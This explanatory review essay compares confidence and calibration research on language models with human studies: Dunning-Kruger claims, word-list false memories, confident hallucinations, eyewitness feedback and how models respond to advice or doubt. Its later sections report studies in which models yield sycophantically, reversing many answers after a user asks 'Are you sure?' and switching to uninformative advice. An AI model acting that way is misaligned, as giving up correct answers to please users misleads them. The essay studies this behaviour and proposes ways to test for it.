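*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares overconfidence across six models and 37 programming languages. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the languages and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers also showed each model pairs of questions, asked which one it was more confident about, and converted the choices into a confidence score for each question. They measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy.

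Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their accuracy more than GPT-4o did. Individual models were also more overconfident in rare programming languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than in common ones such as Python. The researchers conclude that models show a human-like effect, but leave open whether it is purely statistical.

Their design can't rule that out. The researchers use accuracy to decide which languages or models count as weak, then subtract the same accuracy from confidence to measure overconfidence. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while confidence stays at 0.8, underconfidence of 0.1 becomes overconfidence of 0.3. Ranking the languages on half of the questions and measuring overconfidence on the other half would remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of the subtraction.

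Scores from paired comparisons also can't show how confident a model is overall. In Elo, the chess rating system and one of the scoring methods used, one question gains the points that another loses, so the average stays the same however confident the model is. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, as the researchers did, can't restore the missing information, so subtracting accuracy from the average score doesn't measure overconfidence.

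The reported correlations don't measure overestimation either. They relate accuracy to the difference between the two kinds of confidence, and that difference isn't calculated from accuracy. The main correlation is positive, at 0.775. In one passage, the researchers interpret it as greater overestimation where performance is higher, which is the opposite of their main conclusion. They also report the same correlations and p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 is possible with 37 languages, but with six models the lowest possible exact p-value for a rank correlation is about 0.003.

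To get more "participants", the researchers also gave one model different personas, reworded the prompt, or sampled its answers repeatedly. The scores of repeated samples from one model differ mostly by chance, like those of the 400 equally skilled students, so grouping the samples by score is especially likely to produce an artifact.

### Equal confidence and unequal accuracy

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 on computer-generated reasoning questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training. All five models overestimated their accuracy, by 20 percentage points for o1 and up to 60 for GPT-3.5. Their average confidence was very similar, but their accuracy differed greatly. Overestimation is confidence minus accuracy, so the weaker models' larger errors follow from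 their lower accuracy, just as the weakest students overestimate themselves most when all students guess the 65th percentile.

The researchers also had people answer yes-or-no questions from a subset of 2,000. People were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%, overestimating by only 4 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people on these questions but considerably more overconfident. This comparison is more useful than the one between models because differences in accuracy can't explain the difference in overconfidence. However, it doesn't show that performing poorly makes a model more overconfident.

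Sun and colleagues use the term "Dunning–Kruger effect" for a different result, which concerns how accuracy changes with confidence across a single model's answers. When confidence was 10 points lower, accuracy was about 25 points lower for GPT-4o and o1, about 15 for Llama 3.1, and about 5 for people. People who were completely sure were right 81% of the time, and those who thought they had a 50% chance were right 54% of the time. As confidence fell, overconfidence therefore grew in the models and shrank in people.

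Regression to the mean doesn't explain the models' steep slope, because random noise in confidence would make the slope flatter. But a steep slope is not a sign of poor self-knowledge. The person in the earlier example, who states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one, separates the two perfectly but uses too little of the scale. Her accuracy drops by 100 points when her confidence drops by 10, so by this measure she would have a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect than any of the models.

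The slope was also steeper in the more advanced models, whereas Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts that weaker performers judge themselves less accurately. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs (2026)* calls the same result an "inverted" Dunning–Kruger pattern, which shows how loosely researchers use the name.

### Strong models that underestimate themselves

Some newer models understate what they know instead. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on facts about the US economy on particular dates, such as share prices and interest-rate decisions. In the controlled test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It was right on 61% of those it said it did not know, which implies that it was right on nearly all of those it claimed to know. Its claims to know were therefore informative, but it made too few of them. Most of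 the leading models in the study also understated what they knew. These claims concern particular facts, so they don't show how a model rates its overall ability.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports a set of quick experiments in which models estimated their overall ability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates the index by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is one of the two models at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) and Haiku belongs to a lower tier of the Claude family. Recent models generally underestimated themselves.

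The Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear simply because weak and strong models give similar estimates of their own scores. Suppose a weak model has a true score of 140 on some index and a strong one has 160.

| Estimate given by both models | Weak model's error | Strong model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −10 | −30 |
| 150 | +10 | −10 |
| 170 | +30 | +10 |

In every row, the weak model's error is 20 points higher than the strong model's, which equals the difference in their ability. The level of the shared estimate determines only whether the errors look like overestimates or underestimates. The top row resembles Variengien's result, in which both models would underestimate themselves, the stronger one by more.

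The models may give similar estimates because they don't know exactly which model they are. Variengien found that without a prompt identifying them, they usually knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. Even when they could search the web and run code to test their own abilities, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they must be a model released after that. Variengien suggests that models base their self-image more on what they learned about earlier models from their training text than on their own behaviour. If so, a strong model and a weak one could give the same estimate even if they were equally good at judging their own answers.

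### A fairer test for models

The studies differ in what they call weak and in what else could explain their results.

| Comparison | What counts as weak | Explanation that needs no difference in self-judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, six models | A model | Confidence varies less than accuracy |
| The same study, 37 languages | A subject | Confidence varies less than accuracy, and luck affects both the ranking and the error |
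| Sun and colleagues, five models | A model | All the models have similar confidence |
| Sun and colleagues, answers within a model | A question the model is unsure about | The model uses a narrow part of the confidence scale |
| Variengien, recent models | A model | Models of different strength give similar estimates |

A tester who wants to know whether weaker models really judge themselves worse can adapt the experiment by McIntosh and colleagues.

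1. Choose models of widely different accuracy and divide the questions on one subject into two sets. Use the first set only to rank the models.
2. On the second set, have each model rate its confidence in every answer and then estimate how many it got right.
3. Calculate each model's error. Then replace every model's estimate with the average estimate of all the models and calculate the errors again. If the difference between weak and strong models hardly changes, it comes from their accuracy and not from anything particular to their self-estimates.
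4. Compare how well each model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using two-option questions so that meta-d′/d′ can allow for difficulty.

She should analyze subjects and models separately. A model may be overconfident about COBOL because its confidence barely changes between programming languages, even if it judges its answers as well as other models do.

She could also repeat the lesson on the card problems. After a model answers a set of questions, she would train one copy on the subject and another on unrelated material, then have both mark the original answers. Those answers should include plenty of right ones as well as wrong ones, and she should report separately how many of each the copies mark as right. Otherwise a copy that had only become more likely to mark any answer wrong would seem to have learned to recognise its mistakes.

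If answering questions and judging the answers take the same skill, the copy trained on the subject should separate right answers from wrong ones better than the other copy. It may not, because Fu and colleagues found that learning new facts made six of the seven models they tested worse at judging what they could answer.

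## Finding confident errors produced by association

A person who judges most of her memories well can still be sure of an error that an experimenter could have predicted. In 1894 the psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick described reading ten common words to students, among them "spool", "thimble" and "knife". When he later asked for the list, many students included "thread", "needle" and "fork", which they had thought of while listening.

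### Remembering a word that was not there

James Deese studied such errors in 1959. He read people lists of 12 words, all associated with one word that he left out, and asked them to recall each list. His result attracted little attention until Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, turned it into a standard experiment, which psychologists now call the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure. One of the lists, in its longer form, is

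bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy.

The missing word, called the lure, is "sleep". The experiment has four steps.

1. A person hears the list.
2. She writes down every word she can recall, in any order. The experimenter warns her not to guess.
3. After several lists, she sees a mixture of words from the lists, lures and unrelated words, and says whether each is old or new.
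4. For each word she calls old, she says whether she remembers the moment of hearing it or just knows that it was on the list.

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students recalled the lures 40% of the time, and most were confident when they later recognised them. Students in the second experiment said they remembered hearing 72% of the lures they recognised. Many later experiments repeated these results. People typically recall a lure about as often as a word from the middle of the list, and recognise it at least as often as the words they heard. When two speakers read the lists, people will say which of them spoke the lure, although neither did.

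These figures can make memory look worse than it is. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) reviewed 108 sets of results and found that people recalled the lure 34% of the time and a studied word 50% of the time. But each list has only one lure and many studied words, so 89% of the words people reported were right. Someone who recalls half of a 15-word list and adds the lure every time, with no other errors, is still right about 88% of the words they report. Koriat and colleagues also surveyed 38 students who had read about the procedure, and 84% thought a recalled word was about as likely to be a lure as a studied word.

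Across the 108 sets of results, the correlation between overall accuracy and recall of the lure was −0.02, so accuracy is a poor guide to how often people make this error.

### Activation or gist

Psychologists have two main explanations. In the activation account, hearing "bed" partly activates the words that people associate with it, including "sleep". Fifteen such words can activate "sleep" strongly enough to bring it to mind, consciously or not. At the test, the person has to work out whether she heard "sleep" or only thought of it. If she wrongly concludes that she heard it, she has a false memory.

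According to the gist account, people store a verbatim trace, which keeps the exact words, and a gist trace, which keeps their meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list as well as any word on it. A person whose verbatim trace is weak lacks the detail needed to reject "sleep."

The best evidence for activation is that lists tend to mislead people more often when their words are more strongly associated with the lure. Researchers measure association by giving people one word and asking for the first word that comes to mind. Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between how often the words on a list prompted the lure in this way and how often people falsely recalled it. In a later comparison of 55 lists, with false recall ranging from 1% to 65%, the correlation was 0.73. Two of those lists, with the lures "sweet" and "bitter", are both about taste and share several words. People falsely recalled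 "sweet" 54% of the time and "bitter" 1% of the time, a difference that a shared theme alone doesn't explain.

People who have studied a list are also more likely to complete a word fragment with the lure, even though they aren't asked to remember anything. This suggests that the list activates the lure itself as well as a general theme.

Association does not fully explain false recall. The words on the "king" list are strongly associated with "king", but only about 10% of people falsely recalled it. In the comparison of 55 lists, people also made fewer false recalls on lists whose real words they remembered well (a correlation of −0.43), perhaps because remembering the details helped them reject the lure. Koriat and colleagues note that people recall fewer studied words after a delay, while their recall of the lure tends to stay the same or increase. This gives some support to the gist account,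 because it would happen if gist outlasts detail, but it would also happen if people forget the source of a word sooner than the word. The two accounts are hard to separate completely because words with a strong common associate usually have a common theme.

### What warnings can prevent

Warning people about the error helps if they get it before they hear the lists. A warning given after the lists but before the test had no effect in later work by Roediger and his colleagues.

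Pierce, Gallo and colleagues (2005), in *The modality effect in false recognition*, describe two ways of avoiding the error that could explain this difference. In the first, which they call study-based monitoring, a person thinks of the lure while studying and notices that it is missing. In the second, she accepts a word during the test only if she can recall something distinctive about it. An early warning lets her look for the missing word, but after a late one she can only require better evidence, and the lure may already seem as vivid as the real words.

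Miller and Wolford (1999) raised the question of whether a lure really seems more like a memory or people just require less evidence before calling a related word "old". The failure of late warnings suggests that people don't only lower their standard, because if they did, a warning before the test should have led them to raise it again.

### Why confidence gives no protection

The associations that bring "sleep" to mind also make it come easily and seem vivid. Because people use ease and vividness to judge whether a memory is right, the same associations produce both the error and the confidence in it. The same problem arises with Koriat's misleading questions and with the consistent errors that Yax and colleagues found in language models. With the word lists, the experimenter can also choose in advance which error to induce.

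The number of lures in a test affects the discrimination score, as does the number of questions that a model consistently gets wrong. A tester should therefore report confidence in lures separately from confidence in other errors.

### Word lists in a model's prompt

Only a few studies have given these lists to language models, and most put the list in the prompt. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 12 lists in one message. They then asked about 168 words, one message at a time, and repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. The table shows how often the models were wrong about words not on the lists.

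| Model | Wrong about lures | Wrong about other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People wrongly recognise about 70% of the lures from these lists. Among the models, only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly wrongly accepted lures more often than other words. Qwen2 7B had the highest error rate on lures, but it was wrong just as often about unrelated words, so association can't explain its errors.

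*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 eight lists totaling 120 words. The model accepted every studied word in the test, 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. Each test contained eight lures from the studied lists, and the model accepted about one of them, whereas people accept most. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they describe the result as highly consistent with the human effect. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure.

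The main reason for the difference is probably that the model can still process every word of a list in its prompt, like a person who takes the test with the list in front of her. *Memory GAPS* found a similar advantage on immediate recognition, where the model it tested never accepted a word that was not on the list. But in the delayed test, the model wrongly accepted more such words than people did.

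A larger load can also produce errors even when the material is in the prompt. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 invented object-location pairs, then tested it on those pairs and on 980 new combinations of the same parts. The model accepted 17% of the new combinations when each part had appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It still accepted at least 97% of the real pairs. False acceptances also rose during the test, from 13% near the start to 65% at the end, as the questions and replies lengthened the context.

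The model's probabilities still helped distinguish real pairs from new combinations. Cao and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "old" and the probability of "new", which is zero when the two are equally likely. When the parts were those that had appeared most often, it averaged about 0 for new combinations and 8.3 for real pairs. A stricter threshold for answering "old" would therefore have removed many of the false acceptances. It would help much less with people's false memories of lures, which they often hold as firmly as real ones.

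### Removing the exact record

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues come closer to the human experiment by removing the model's access to the exact words. They used hybrid models, which keep two records of the text they have read. One has a separate entry for each token, and the model can look up particular entries. The other, called the recurrent state, is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads.

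The researchers had each model read lists of 8 to 10 associated words, then deleted one of the two records and asked whether the lure was in the list. No model accepted any lures when it had both records. The table shows the results when only the summary remained.

| Model | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Listed words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
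| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

The low rates for unrelated words show that the models were not just answering yes to everything. The two largest models had only one run of 100 lists each, so their figures are less certain.

With only the token record, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B accepted at most 1% of the lures. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60%, but also 56% of the unrelated words, which suggests a general tendency to answer yes.

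The summary also seems to lose information about which parts belong together. After reading a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the summary often accepted "sunlight". They rarely accepted a compound word when only one of its parts had appeared.

This looks like gist without verbatim detail, although activation of associated words could produce the same replies. The situation is also artificial, because the models normally use both records and then make no such errors. A more practical test would use chatbots that replace the early part of a long conversation with a written summary. The tester could ask whether a related but absent item had come up, both before and after the replacement, and record the model's confidence each time. The existing list experiments count yes-or-no replies to lures, so they can't show whether models are as sure of lures as of words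 that were on the list.

### Certain errors about facts in the weights

When a chatbot invents a birthplace, the prompt usually contains no text it could check, so it has to rely on its weights. Its error therefore resembles a false memory more than an error about a list in the prompt does. Researchers call such fluent false statements hallucinations.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the right answer stored. The researchers measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the generated answer and semantic entropy, which is low when a model's sampled answers all mean the same thing. A significant share of the hallucinations lay above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from hallucinations.

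A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), puts that share at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These are percentages of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer, so they don't show how often it hallucinates overall. High-certainty errors also appeared at other thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. Correct answers were generally more certain, but many had low certainty. A filter strict enough to catch the most certain errors would therefore discard many correct answers.

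Thinking for longer may not help. Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models hallucinated with high confidence and reinforced their errors when they reflected on them.

None of this proves that association causes the errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing. Such guesses should often have low certainty, so a good measure of confidence could catch them. This explanation fits confident errors less well, especially when the model has the right answer. But Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations arise when a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts. A model could be certain of such a false statement, so high certainty alone doesn't rule out their account.

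### Testing whether association is responsible

A tester who can train a model could create the association herself.

1. Invent a set of people. Write texts that repeatedly connect half of them with one city, where they work or visit friends, without saying that they were born there. Mention the others just as often, but spread their activities over many cities.
2. State the birthplaces of half the people in each group, the same number of times for each person. Make sure that the birthplace is never the city that the texts connect with the person.
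3. Train the model on the texts, ask where each person was born, and record its confidence in each answer.
4. Compare the wrong answers in the two groups.

If association causes confident errors, the model should tend to answer wrongly with the city a person is strongly linked to, and it should be more confident in that answer than in its other errors. The names of people with and without such a link are equally familiar, so familiarity with the name can't explain a difference between the two groups.

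The test is stronger when the texts state the person's birthplace. If the model answers with the linked city but gives the correct birthplace under another prompt, the association has overridden a fact the model has learned. When the texts don't state the birthplace, the linked city is a reasonable guess, since many people work near where they were born, and somewhat higher confidence in it would be justified.

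With an existing model, the tester can imitate the measure that predicts which word lists mislead people. For the question about Australia's capital, she would give the model the word "Australia" in a separate context and ask for the first city that comes to mind. She would repeat this many times and use how often the model answers "Sydney" to measure the strength of the association. She would do the same for many questions and check, among those of similar difficulty, whether the model is more confident in the wrong answer when the association is stronger.

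She could also add a warning to the prompt that the most obvious answer may be wrong. The model would read it after learning the facts in its weights, and similarly late warnings failed to help people, so she should test whether it works. The warning may just make the model less confident in everything, so she should check whether confidence falls more for errors produced by association than for right answers.

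### Misremembering, hallucinating and confabulating

People in the word-list experiment know the word "sleep" but mistakenly believe they heard it on a particular occasion. A model that gives a wrong birthplace is wrong about a fact, and the right answer may never have appeared in its training data, in which case it has nothing to misremember. The model also has no memory of reading anything in training, so the human failure to identify a memory's source has no direct equivalent for facts stored in the weights.

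Some researchers therefore prefer to compare these errors with confabulation. In neurology, the word describes false accounts that some patients with brain damage give without meaning to deceive. For example, a patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say he spent yesterday at the office. The comparison suits a model that produces a fluent answer when it lacks the fact. Unlike "hallucination" in its ordinary sense, "confabulation" doesn't suggest that the model perceives something.

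Confabulation describes a model's error less well when the model has the right answer stored, because there is no gap in memory to fill. A strong association with a wrong answer might explain the error instead. The comparison also implies that the speaker has no sign of the error, but a model's probabilities often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Finally, a patient confabulates because a memory system that once worked normally has broken down, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same ordinary process.

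For a tester, telling the two kinds of error apart matters more than what they are called. She can use other prompts or a short hint to see whether the model can produce the right answer, allowing for lucky guesses, and then check whether the wrong answer is strongly associated with the question. If the fact seems to be missing, the model should have declined to answer. If the fact is there but an associate has displaced it, the model may need help retrieving it, and its high confidence is no reason to accept the wrong answer.

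## Recording confidence before feedback can change it

A person's confidence in an answer can rise after hearing what others say about it. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes a case in which this helped send an innocent man to prison. When police showed Jennifer Thompson photographs of men who might have raped her, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." The police then told her things that seemed to confirm her choice, and she grew more certain. At the trial in 1985 she confidently identified Ronald Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out.

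### Witnesses who hear that they were right

Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that a single remark can cause this kind of change. People watched a security video of a gunman and then tried to pick him out from a set of photographs. His photograph was not in the set, so all 352 picked an innocent person. Some then heard "Good, you identified the suspect", some heard that the suspect was someone else, and the rest heard nothing. Everyone then answered questions such as how certain they had been when they chose and how good their view of the gunman had been.

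People who were told they were right remembered having been more certain and having had a better view. People were assigned at random to hear this or not, so the groups should have been about equally certain beforehand.

A witness who learns that the police suspect the man she identified can reasonably become more confident, because the police may have other evidence, but this gives her no reason to remember having been more confident earlier. Wells and Bradfield asked about past confidence, so they could separate a distorted memory from a reasonable change of mind. The difference matters in court because a jury that hears both the police evidence and a witness whose confidence came from it may count the same evidence twice.

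*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined 20 published studies, which had about 7,000 participants in total. The table shows the effects of confirming feedback, as listed in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*.

| What the witness reported | Increase, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Certainty about the choice | 0.98 |
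| Willingness to testify in court | 0.98 |
| Having a good basis for the choice | 0.90 |
| Ease of making the choice | 0.86 |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 |
| Attention paid | 0.48 |

If the ratings form a bell curve, an increase of 0.98 standard deviations means the average witness with feedback reports more certainty than about 84% of those without it. Among mistaken witnesses, the share reporting at least 80% confidence rose from 6% to 29% (Smalarz, 2015, *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*).

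Feedback also raises the confidence of witnesses who chose correctly, but by less, so confidence becomes a poorer guide to who is right. In a 2014 experiment that Smalarz describes, people watched videos of witnesses testifying and judged whether each had identified the right person. Among witnesses who had received no feedback, people believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. Among those who had received confirming feedback, they believed about 63% of both groups.

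Feedback affects real witnesses too. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, Wright and Skagerberg (2007) questioned 134 witnesses to crimes in the United Kingdom before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect. Several of the answers they gave before the feedback distinguished witnesses who had picked the suspect from those who had picked someone else.

### What reduces the effect

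Wells and Bradfield suggested that witnesses never form a clear memory of how confident they were. When someone asks later, they work out an answer from what they now know, much as people infer a feeling of knowing from cues. A witness might reason that she must have had a good view, since she picked the right man.

If so, making people think about their confidence before they receive feedback should protect them. In a 1999 experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people first spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. Waiting did not help in the same way in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003), a study of 253 students. When either the feedback or the questions about confidence were delayed by 48 hours, confirming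 feedback distorted the students' memories about as much as it did without a delay.

Witnesses can't correct for the influence of feedback themselves. Most of those in the 1998 experiments denied that the feedback had affected their answers, but it had affected them as much as it had affected the witnesses who admitted it.

Smalarz tested another safeguard by filming witnesses as they answered questions about their confidence, before they received feedback, and showing the film to the people judging them. The film did not appear to prevent or correct the effects of feedback. Unlike in 2014, however, feedback did not make people worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so there was no such loss for the film to repair. An early record still preserves what the witness first said, but the people who see it may not give it enough weight.

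### Confidence taken at once

Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's confidence is informative if the police record it before anything can change it. They list five conditions for a police lineup, in which a witness sees the suspect among "fillers", people the police know are innocent.

1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
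4. The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
5. That person records the witness's confidence as soon as she chooses.

The fourth condition prevents accidental hints as well as deliberate ones. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, some of the people running lineups believed they knew the culprit's position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position reported much more confidence, even though everyone running a lineup had followed a script. All the people running lineups believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

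Wixted and Wells reanalysed three earlier experiments and found that witnesses who identified a suspect were right 61% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest. The correlation between confidence and accuracy in these experiments averaged only 0.37, and earlier researchers had concluded from such modest correlations that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation can be modest despite this difference because it also depends on how many witnesses choose each level of confidence.

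The figures are also higher because Wixted and Wells counted only choices of the suspect. If a witness picks a filler, the police already know that she is wrong. Suppose that 100 highly confident witnesses choose someone, of whom 85 pick the culprit and 15 pick a person from a lineup that does not include him. They are right 85% of the time. But in a fair lineup of six, only about one in six of those 15 errors, or 2.5, would fall on the innocent suspect. When these witnesses identify a suspect, they are right 85 times out of 87.5, or 97% of the time.

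Across 15 studies that used a 100-point scale, identifications of suspects were correct 63.7% of the time when confidence was 0 to 20, and 97.1% of the time when it was 90 to 100. The culprit was in about half of the lineups. Police lineups may include the culprit less often, which would lower both figures. The table shows how far they would fall if witnesses behaved the same way.

| Lineups that include the culprit | Right at low confidence | Right at high confidence |
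|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 97% |
| 25% | 37% | 92% |
| 10% | 16% | 79% |

A high-confidence identification is also less reliable when the lineup is unfair, meaning that the suspect stands out. In one study, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with unfair ones. In another, the figures for high confidence were about 86% and 66%. Wixted and Wells could not explain why even the fair lineups in the second study did worse than usual.

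The five conditions often do not hold. Smalarz cites a 2013 survey of 1,377 American law enforcement agencies in which only 31% used lineups run by someone who did not know which person was the suspect. Following the official procedure may not be enough either, because an officer who tells a witness beforehand that the police have "got the guy" can largely cancel the effect of the later warning that the culprit may not be in the lineup.

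Wixted and Wells therefore limit their claim about high confidence to places with these safeguards. They think low initial confidence is always a warning, and note that in most of the DNA cases with a mistaken witness, the witness was hesitant at the first identification. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) go further in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, arguing that confidence can indicate accuracy even under poorer conditions. On this view, a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from whether the police followed every step, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

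### A model that can see its earlier answer

Language models receive feedback whenever a user agrees or objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how this feedback changes the models' confidence. Most of its results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities.

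1. The model chose an option, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options.
2. They asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".
3. They told it that another model, whose accuracy they stated as between 50% and 100%, agreed with it or disagreed with it. In a third condition they hid the other model's answer. There was no other model, so the researchers could choose the advice freely.
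4. The model gave a final answer, and they measured its confidence in its first choice again.

In this design, which is impossible with people, the researchers knew the model's initial confidence but the model had no record of it. In half of the conditions, the researchers also hid its initial answer.

They compared the final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who combines the initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy according to the rules of probability. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The ideal confidence in b is

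(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The model should lose some confidence but keep its answer. The next table gives the average difference between the model's confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Without advice, the model's confidence was almost ideal when its answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when its answer was visible. Seeing its answer gave the model no new evidence about the city, so the increase was unwarranted. With its answer visible and no advice, the model also never changed that answer. When the researchers replaced its answers to a very easy question with wrong ones, it corrected them 74.5% of the time, so it was not merely copying what it was shown.

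But when the first answer was hidden, advice that contradicted it lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example above, this would lower confidence in b to 37% instead of 63%, and the model would switch to a. Advice that agreed with the model raised its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. In the witness experiments, by contrast, confirmation had the more consistent effect.

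The model gained too much confidence from seeing its answer and lost too much from the disagreement. These errors partly cancel, which makes the bottom-right figure look close to ideal. A tester who measured only this condition could wrongly conclude that the model responds sensibly to disagreement.

An ideal observer would change its answer only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. The model changed its answer much more readily than that when the answer was hidden.

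| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Model usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of yielding without a reason, because an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept answers it could see, but Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so these errors are not universal. All of these models are old, so a tester should check any new model for both errors.

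### Confidence that rises through a debate

A model may also become more confident while an opponent argues against it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates between ten models. Each side made three speeches and gave a private estimate of its chance of winning after each one.

The right level of confidence for a single debater is hard to determine, since its arguments may really be better. But one side must win and the other lose, so their chances of winning add up to 100%, and well-calibrated estimates would average 50% across all debaters. The debaters' estimates averaged 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher.

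| Type of debate | After the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, told that its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The rise in the last row is the hardest to justify, because the models had been told the correct odds. It was also the smallest rise, so telling them helped. College students in an earlier study of debating were about as overconfident before they began. Their estimates averaged 65% but varied much more than the models'.

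Opposition lowered confidence too far in the latitude experiment, but confidence rose in the debates despite opposition. One possible reason is that a debater can see its own speeches and must keep defending them, which could strengthen the tendency to favour an answer it can see. Another is that the debaters made each estimate just after writing a speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. A tester could check the first explanation by having a model that wrote none of the speeches read the debate and estimate each side's chances of winning.

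### Doubt and agreement from a user

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives a model no evidence about the answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models nevertheless reversed about 46% of their answers after this question, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

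Counting how often a model reverses its answers can't show whether it is yielding to pressure, because some of those answers are wrong and should be reversed. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence. A user objects to every answer, and the model switches half of them at random. It gives up 40 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, leaving 50 right. A model that made good use of the objection would have switched mostly wrong answers.

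SycoBench-600, a test described in *FIGS* (2026), takes this into account. It varies whether the user expresses doubt, claims authority or suggests a wrong answer, and it reports how selectively the model corrects itself as well as how often it gives in. Most of its items involve a single exchange, so pressure cannot build up over a conversation. *FIGS* also separates acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim, so a model that replies "I understand why you doubt this" but keeps its answer has not given in.

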